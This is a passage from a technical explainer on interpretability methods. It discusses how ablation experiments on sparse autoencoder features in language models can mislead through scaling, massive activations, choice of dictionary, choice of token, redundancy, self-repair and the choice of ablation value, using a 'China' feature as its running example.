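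Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained dictionary with equally rare features in an untrained dictionary that had random directions. Ablating the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of ablating the random ones, measured by KL divergence (interval 0.46 to 0.96). Dividing each effect by the length of the removed vector reversed the comparison, giving the trained features 1.69 times the effect of the random ones (interval 1.17 to 2.50). Both differences were statistically significant.

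Dividing by length probably doesn't fully correct for size. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so an edit twice as long has about four times the effect, and dividing by length still leaves a factor of two. The random features presumably had the longer vectors here, so a fuller correction would favour the trained ones even more.

The unscaled effect on a model's answer shows whether that answer depends on what a China feature contributes to a prompt. Scaling matters when comparing the feature with a control or with features from another dictionary.

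The other choice is whether to include the special marker that many models read at the start of every text. A public Gemma dictionary reconstructs the activation at this marker badly, with a cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including the marker lowers the dictionary's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to variance, so −3.5 means that the squared error is 4.5 times the variance. Noël lists the treatment of special tokens among the choices that can reverse a comparison, but demonstrates a full reversal only for edit size.

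### Massive activations

The first token of a text often has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. They occur at a few tokens, depend little on the text, and attract attention from other tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how massive activations distort the ranking of features by ablation damage.

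In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction v accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along v, or with several features that point mostly elsewhere and cancel each other out. For example, let u be a direction at right angles to v, and take two features with directions

d₁ = 0.2v + 0.98u

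d₂ = 0.2v − 0.98u

If d₁ and d₂ both have strength 250, d₁ contributes 50v + 245u and d₂ contributes 50v − 245u. The parts along u cancel, leaving 100v. Ablating d₁ alone leaves 50v − 245u, which removes 50 units along v but also adds a component of −245 along u that the original activation didn't have. The model's output may change a lot as a result, even though u played no part in the original computation.

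Delisle and Tan tested this by splitting each feature's contribution into the part along v and the rest, then ablating each part separately. The table gives the increase in the model's loss, summed over the 50 features that did the most damage when ablated individually.

| Model | Whole contribution | Part along v | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
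| Pythia 1.4B | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.84 |

The damage from removing each part separately doesn't have to add up to the damage from removing both, because the loss is not a linear function of the activation. Removing only the rest reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models that Delisle and Tan highlight, and 71–107% across all nine models in this test.

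A large effect from the part outside v does not prove that the ablation broke a cancellation, because any ordinary feature that has little to do with v would show the same pattern. This probably explains the result for Gemma 2 2B. Measuring the cancellation directly gives stronger evidence. Delisle and Tan took the features most aligned with v and divided the sum of the squared lengths of their parts outside v by the squared length of those parts combined. The ratio was 457 in Qwen, so these parts cancelled almost completely. It was 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B and about 1 for random sets of features.

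Removing such features together should also do less damage outside v, because the parts that cancel each other are removed together. This happened in Qwen when Delisle and Tan ablated 141 aligned features at once. The loss rose by 7.72. Removing only the parts along v raised it by 6.11, and removing only the parts outside v raised it by 0.66.

When features are ranked by damage, features of this kind displace more meaningful ones from the top. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 random features. In a grammar task, exchanging the values of five features should switch the model between "is" and "are". Exchanging the values of features from the top 50 never did this in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. After the researchers excluded features aligned with v from the ranking,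 the exchange worked with the new top 50 in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

Gemma 2 2B is much less affected. Its most damaging features recurred in 87% of comparisons, and success on the grammar task was about 65% whether or not aligned features were excluded. This is reassuring for the country experiments in Gemma 2 2B, where Deng and colleagues picked groups of features by their effect on the output. The same procedure would be riskier in GPT-2 or Qwen.

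Leaving out the first token can help without retraining the SAE. When Delisle and Tan ignored the loss at that position in GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred in other SAEs rose from 5.5% to 70%. But in Qwen, the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance after they excluded the first position, so this fix would not be enough there.

### The same word in two dictionaries

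Cho and colleagues avoided the top-token problem by averaging each feature's effect over all tokens where it was active. Their methods section states this, although Noël's audit lists the paper as not stating the position. The averaged effect still depends on the dictionary, because features are active at different numbers of tokens in different dictionaries. In Noël's six public dictionaries, the typical number ranged from 31 to 367 on the same text.

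Cho and colleagues studied features tied to a single word in six models (GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B). The dictionaries came from three families that were trained differently: GemmaScope (with a similar, older set for GPT-2), LlamaScope, and BatchTopK SAEs. They removed each feature's contribution, measured how much the logit of its word changed, and compared that with the change from removing random features of similar strength.

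Ablating the single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model-SAE pair. Cho and colleagues conclude that the features are causally necessary for the word. But the typical effect was small. With the GemmaScope features in Gemma 2 2B, the median fall was 0.0024, which makes a word about 0.2% less likely relative to the others. Evidently, the model can still produce the word in most cases.

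For a "China" feature, this test would show whether removing the feature makes the model less likely to write "China", but not whether the model needs it to answer "Beijing".

The measured effect depended on layer depth. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating GemmaScope features in the first quarter of the layers caused an average fall of 0.020, compared with 0.262 in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues suggest that late ablations change the output directly, whereas early ones disrupt the layers that follow. In the Gemma models, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as late ones did. But most of that ratio could be due to early layers having more layers after them. In a model with 26 layers, the first six have on average nine times as many later layers as the last six.

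The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average fall was largest in the second layer, at 1.83, and was only 0.1 to 0.6 in most of the last quarter of the layers.

The paper's main finding is the difference between families. Cho and colleagues ablated each feature and read off a prediction at the same layer. The word's rank in that prediction stayed within about twice its previous rank for 96–98% of LlamaScope features, compared with 62–71% of GemmaScope features on the Gemma 2 models. They describe the LlamaScope features as redundant because the word keeps its rank without them.

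This comparison has two weaknesses. The experiments used LlamaScope only with Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the GemmaScope results come from Gemma, so the base model differs too, although the paper's summary presents it as the same. A stable rank also doesn't imply a small effect, because a word's logit can fall a good deal without changing its rank if it starts well above the others. In Llama, the median fall in the word's final logit was 0.37, compared with 0.0024 in Gemma.

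The comparison between the GemmaScope and BatchTopK dictionaries is more informative, because both were available for Gemma 2 2B. For the word piece "al" at layer 22, ablating the GemmaScope feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. The choice of dictionary might therefore change a researcher's conclusion about how much the model relies on the feature. However, the two features may not represent quite the same thing, since one is labeled as the word "et" and the other as the abbreviation "et al."

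For code and mathematical terms, 93% of matched features affected a similar number of later layers in both dictionaries, compared with 48% for content words and 29% for function words. Cho and colleagues don't report country names separately.

One likely cause of such differences is the number of features that a dictionary activates at once. Cho and colleagues compared four TopK SAEs, which activate a fixed number of features per token, at one early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Ablating a single-word feature lowered its word's logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100. When fewer features reconstruct an activation, each has to contribute more. Noël found the same tendency when halving the number of active features. A China feature could therefore look four times as important in a sparser dictionary for the same model. In JumpReLU SAEs, which let the number of active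 features vary, the effect stayed close to 0.04 at all three sparsity levels.

### When a feature's score doesn't predict its effect

The choice of token also matters when researchers are still searching for the right features. Many methods score features by how well their strength at the last token predicts the model's answer. Guo and colleagues compared such scores with an estimate of the ablation's effect that uses the model's gradients:

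effect of ablation ≈ − Σₜ aₜ (d · gₜ)

Here aₜ is the feature's strength at token t, d is its direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the activation at that token. At each token, the formula multiplies the amount the edit removes by the answer's sensitivity to that removal, then adds the results across tokens.

A score computed only at the last token includes only one of these terms. If a feature is active at "Turkey" and inactive at the last token of "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the score predicts that ablating it will have no effect. In about 30% to 37% of the ablations that Guo and colleagues examined in GPT-2 and the two Gemma 2 models, their estimate gave a clear effect but the prediction from the last token was zero or close to it. Almost all of these features were never active at the last token. This could be a common problem for questions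 about countries, because the country's name usually comes before the last token.

Averaging the scores over all tokens fixed most of this problem, but the predicted effects were still too large. One reason is that features are correlated, as in the earlier example with two identical quantities. Another is that a feature's relation to the answer across prompts can differ from the effect of slightly changing that feature within one prompt.

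A third error comes from multiplying average feature strength by average sensitivity when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together, which can affect rare features in particular. Suppose a China feature has strength 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and each unit of strength has an effect of 0.5 on that prompt and 0 on the others. The feature's average effect is 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying its average strength of 1 by the average sensitivity of 0.05 gives 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

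Guo and colleagues found that sets of features chosen by a gradient estimate had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The features in Delisle and Tan's study show that ranking by effect can be very misleading, but Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the first token out of their edits. Their gradient estimate can help find candidates for a China feature.

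### Removing a China feature at one token or at all of them

The gradient formula also shows how the effect of ablating a China feature varies across the tokens of "The capital of China is". The numbers below are invented and describe one feature in a middle layer.

| Token | Strength | Fall in log-odds of "Beijing" per unit | Estimated fall if removed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
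| "China" | 40 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| "is" | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| All tokens | | | 5.0 |

The feature is four times as strong at "China" as at "is", yet removing it at "is" has the larger effect. An experimenter who ablated it only where it is strongest would miss more than half of the total estimated effect. The estimates add up exactly only for small edits, so in a real model, removing the feature at both tokens could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum.

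Ablating at "China" works best in early layers, before attention has carried information about the country to the last token. In late layers, the ablation may come too late to matter. Noël measured how much an ablation changed the output at the ablated token and three tokens later. In Gemma 2 2B, the later change was 38% as large as the change at the ablated token for layer 5, 36% for layer 12, 8% for layer 19 and 2% for layer 24. If ablating a feature at "China" in layer 24 leaves "Beijing" unchanged, that is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

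The experimenter must also measure the output at the right token. Noël's main measurements take the KL divergence at the ablated token. In this prompt, that would show how ablating at "China" changes the prediction of "is", the next word. To see the effect on "Beijing", the experimenter has to ablate at "China" and read the prediction at "is".

Ablating at the last token has the opposite weakness. In early layers, the feature is probably inactive at that token, so the ablation changes nothing. In late layers it may be active, but by then the model may be close to choosing a word, and a feature that appears to represent China could mainly promote "Beijing". The question about China's currency is therefore especially important for ablations at the last token, while prompts that describe the country without naming it matter more for ablations at the name.

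Removing the feature at every token covers both routes and is the best test of whether the answer depends on the feature at that layer. It is also the largest edit, so it has the greatest risk of general damage, particularly if the feature is active in example sentences or at other words. The edit should exclude the first token unless the question is about that token.

Country prompts have an advantage over the ordinary text in Noël's experiments because the prompt determines where the country's name and the last token are. A researcher can therefore compare two dictionaries at the same tokens without using either dictionary to choose them. If one dictionary's China feature still appears four times as important as the other's, the next things to compare are the lengths of the removed vectors and the number of features active at each token.

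## When the model compensates and ablation shows too little

A model may normally use a China feature even if it still answers "Beijing" after that feature is ablated. Other features may also represent the country (redundancy), or other parts of the model may compensate for the loss (self-repair). In both cases, the ablation has a smaller effect than the feature's normal contribution.

### Name features in GPT-2 small

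Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, encountered this problem when studying how GPT-2 small predicts people's names. The prompts have the form "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". On every test prompt, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name, by about 3.7 on average.

Munigety trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that activated strongly when the name was the right answer (a mean of 30 to 52) and weakly when it was the repeated name (0 to 7). Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts whose answer was its name, and hardly changed it on the others. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when fifteen of the features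 were ablated together. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

A feature can contribute to the model's preference for the right name without its removal changing that preference, because the model prefers the right name whenever the logit difference is above zero. In the single-feature test, the difference started at 3.77, and ablating a feature reduced it to 3.10 on average. The odds of the right name over the wrong one fell by about half, from about 43 to 1 to about 22 to 1. To change the preferred name, removing a feature would have to lower the difference by more than 3.77.

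The 98% looks like strong evidence of redundancy, but it's weaker than it seems. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right answer, so most of the ablated features were probably almost inactive on any given prompt. If each feature costs 0.67 on its own name's prompts and the names are equally common, removing ten should lower the average by

10/16 × 0.67 ≈ 0.42

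The measured fall was 0.39, from 3.71 to 3.32. Removing ten features therefore had about the effect expected from removing one relevant feature on 10 of every 16 prompts. Removing five more made almost no difference (3.33). The experiment shows that the model rarely depends on its most selective feature for a name, but it barely tests whether other features for the same name could compensate for its loss.

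One could test that by taking only the prompts with "Mary" as the answer and removing more and more of the features that respond to "Mary" there. If removing five together lowered performance by much more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, the features had been compensating for each other.

The rest of the logit difference could come from several places. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the activation's variance, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary. A feature's share of the variance need not match its share of the effect, however. The ablation also covers only one token in one layer, so attention heads in later layers can still copy the name from its position earlier in the prompt.

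A feature's effect also changed with the wording of the prompt. Munigety rewrote the prompts as "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features stayed nearly as strong as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell to 0.42. The paper gives 0.89 for the original wording in this comparison, not 0.67, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Someone who had used only the new wording might have dismissed some of these features, such as the one for "Sid", whose ablation lowered the logit difference by just 0.08.

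The most selective features also weren't the most influential. The "Sid" feature was 321 times as strong when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but ablating it had an effect of only 0.34. The "Jane" feature had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56, but ten points are too few to distinguish that reliably from zero. A ratio can also be very high simply because its denominator is close to zero.

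### Later parts that make up for a loss

Redundant features already carry the information before the ablation, so they can compensate without changing. In self-repair, a later component changes its output after the ablation, and this change cancels part of the damage.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the history of the idea. Wang and colleagues saw self-repair in the same name task. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt, "backup" heads took over part of the work, and heads that normally push against the right name had less effect. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a few neurons, and concluded that it is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

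Normalisation compensates for an ablation almost automatically. Before computing logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If an ablation removes a large contribution and the vector shrinks by 5%, the remaining contributions are scaled up by about 5% (1/0.95). This can restore part of a logit difference, although scaling all the logits equally can't change which answer ranks first.

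Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later units suppress the right answer in every ordinary run, in proportion to a signal from earlier in the model. An ablation weakens that signal, so these units suppress the answer less. On this account, much of the remaining self-repair is this reduced suppression rather than a reaction to damage.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by gradually weakening a signal. Four open models (versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) judged statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the researchers found a "core" of one or two neurons. Setting the core's activation to its value on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

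Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement and a* its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a*)/2. A dose λ sets the neuron to

m + λ(a − a*)/2

At λ = +1 the neuron has its unedited value. At λ = 0 its value is midway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has its value from the partner statement, which reverses the signal, as in an interchange intervention.

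With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what each later unit contributed to the verdict. They replaced the unit's value with the one it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. That fall is the contribution E. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they found approximately

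E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. They call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the word "false". For true statements, its own term is −0.404 and its slope is −0.399. The formula gives −0.404 − 0.399 ≈ −0.80 in the unedited model, compared with a measured value of −0.77. At the midpoint, it gives −0.40. With the signal reversed, it gives about 0, compared with a measured value of +0.02.

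Removing the core's signal halves how strongly this neuron pushes against the right verdict, so the verdict falls by less than it otherwise would. The neuron still pushes against the right verdict after the ablation, but a researcher who compared only the runs before and after might conclude that it had started to push toward it.

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions don't show how common counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output directions promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". In the models with two core neurons, editing both moved the later units more than editing either one did, and at low doses the effect was larger than the two separate effects combined. When only one was edited, the other evidently still carried part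 of the signal, so redundancy in the core also made the measured response smaller.

They fitted each line to three doses (+1, 0 and −1) and then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal drops below some level. It doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones and a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new contributions with about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond −1, the response flattens and the lines no longer fit.

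The size of a slope also seems to depend on the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to compare the direction the core writes to with the directions each later unit reads from. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match predicted a unit's contribution in ordinary runs about as well as it predicted the slope, so this result is better evidence for a standing connection between the core and the unit than for the exact law.

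Normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked for it. But their edits replace a value instead of deleting it, so the vector shrinks less than it might after an ordinary ablation. They also can't rule out units that are inactive in normal runs and respond only after an ablation, which would be self-repair in the original sense.

The name task in GPT-2 small gave a similar result. The core was two attention heads in layer 9 that copy the right name. Of the ten later heads that the edit could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of these seven are among the backup heads that Wang and colleagues described. A negative slope doesn't show whether "backup" is the wrong word for them, because a head that supports the right name more as the core weakens also has a negative slope.

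Head 7 in layer 10, which suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, had by far the steepest slope, −0.886. This head comes after the layer where Munigety ablated the name features. If removing a name feature also makes the head suppress that name less, the measured 0.67 leaves out part of the feature's contribution.

The evidence covers true-or-false verdicts in four models and one name task in a fifth. The units were neurons, attention heads and directions that Ahmad and colleagues derived from the weights. No one has yet shown that SAE features for countries have counterweights of this kind.

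### Why zero is not a neutral value

Any fixed value v that an experimenter gives a neuron corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a*)

Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as swapping in the activation from the false statement. On the false statement, the same edit gives a dose of +2 and strengthens the correct verdict. The experimenter wanted to remove the information about truth, but the edit makes every statement look false.

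Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* that ablating a component deletes information it was carrying and may also insert misleading information about the input. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model relies on the component. They propose replacing the component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss, since that constant should insert the least misleading information.

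Mean-ablation is often closer to neutral than zero-ablation, but how close depends on which prompts are averaged. If a fraction q of them belongs to the same class as the prompt under test, the average dose is 2q − 1. This is 0 for a balanced set and +1 for a set drawn entirely from the same class, in which case the edit removes, on average, nothing that distinguishes the classes.

Individual prompts can end up far from the average because the formula divides by a − a*, which is sometimes small. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablations with doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In the name task, mean-ablating one of the two core heads put 40% of the prompt pairs outside −1 to +1, compared with 8% for the other. Replacing a value with one from a random prompt is even less controlled, because the signal changes little if that prompt belongs to the same class and roughly reverses if it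 belongs to the opposite class. This may be one reason self-repair has looked so noisy.

In a small test on Gemma 2 2B, two ways of ablating the same attention head moved an SAE feature's strength in opposite directions. The feature, in layer 12, responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Setting the head's output to zero lowered the feature's strength by 57%, while setting it to its mean raised the strength by 7%. An experimenter using only the first method would have concluded that this head drives the feature.

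The head had probably never output exactly zero during training, so some of the 57% may come from the unfamiliar value. The 7% may be too low, because all the prompts that went into the mean contained a repeated word, and the mean may have preserved part of what the head normally contributes after a repetition. A mean that included prompts without repetition would be a better test. Other parts of the model might also have compensated for the head. Both numbers come from a single run.

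### A small effect from a country feature

Ablating a China feature can have an effect even if the model still answers "Beijing". If the ablation lowers the log-odds of "Beijing" by 0.67, the average effect of a name feature, the probability falls only from 0.97 to 0.94.

If even the log-odds barely move, the researcher should remove more of the features that respond to China, at more layers, before concluding that the model doesn't use them. Deng and colleagues did this with whole components instead of single features. A large joint effect would show that the single features were redundant, provided that removing equally large sets of random features had a much smaller effect.

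A researcher can test for self-repair by holding a component suspected of compensating at its original value while ablating the feature. Ahmad and colleagues did something similar in GPT-2, where one head responded to the core mainly through head 7 in layer 10. When they included head 7 in the edit, so that it could no longer respond freely, the other head's slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. But a researcher shouldn't freeze everything after the ablated layer, because that could also block the effect the experiment is meant to measure. For example, a China feature may affect "Beijing" only through later layers that retrieve the capital.

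Using matched random features as a control doesn't correct for self-repair. Other parts of the model may compensate for the loss of a China feature but not for the loss of a random feature of the same strength. Ablating the China feature could then look no more damaging than ablating the control, even though the China feature normally contributes more.

So a small effect is evidence that the model can answer these prompts without the ablated feature, but poor evidence that the feature doesn't represent China.

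### A large effect from a country feature

A large effect needs to be checked, because the ablation may have added misleading information. Suppose a China feature has strength 50 on "the capital of China is" and 0 on the same question about Peru. The midpoint is 25, so zero-ablation is a dose of −1. Zero is an ordinary value for the feature, but it is the value for a prompt about a different country. Setting the feature to zero therefore removes evidence that the prompt is about China and also adds evidence that it isn't.

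The edited state is also unusual because the Peru feature is off, so neither country's feature is active even though the prompt names a country. The model may respond to this combination with particular guesses, which could partly explain why Gemma named European capitals after losing its China component.

The researcher can lower the feature in steps and record the log-odds of "Beijing" at each one:

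| Strength of the China feature | Dose relative to Peru |
|---|---|
| 50 | +1 |
| 37.5 | +½ |
| 25 | 0 |
| 12.5 | −½ |
| 0 | −1 |
| −50 | −3 |

If the response is roughly linear, half of the fall at zero should already appear at 25. In that case the answer depends on the feature throughout its normal range, and any counterweights have made the effect look smaller. If "Beijing" hardly falls until the strength is near zero, a weak China signal is enough for the answer. If it falls only at −50, the kind of negative clamping that Lindsey and colleagues used on Texas, the result doesn't show that the model needs the feature.
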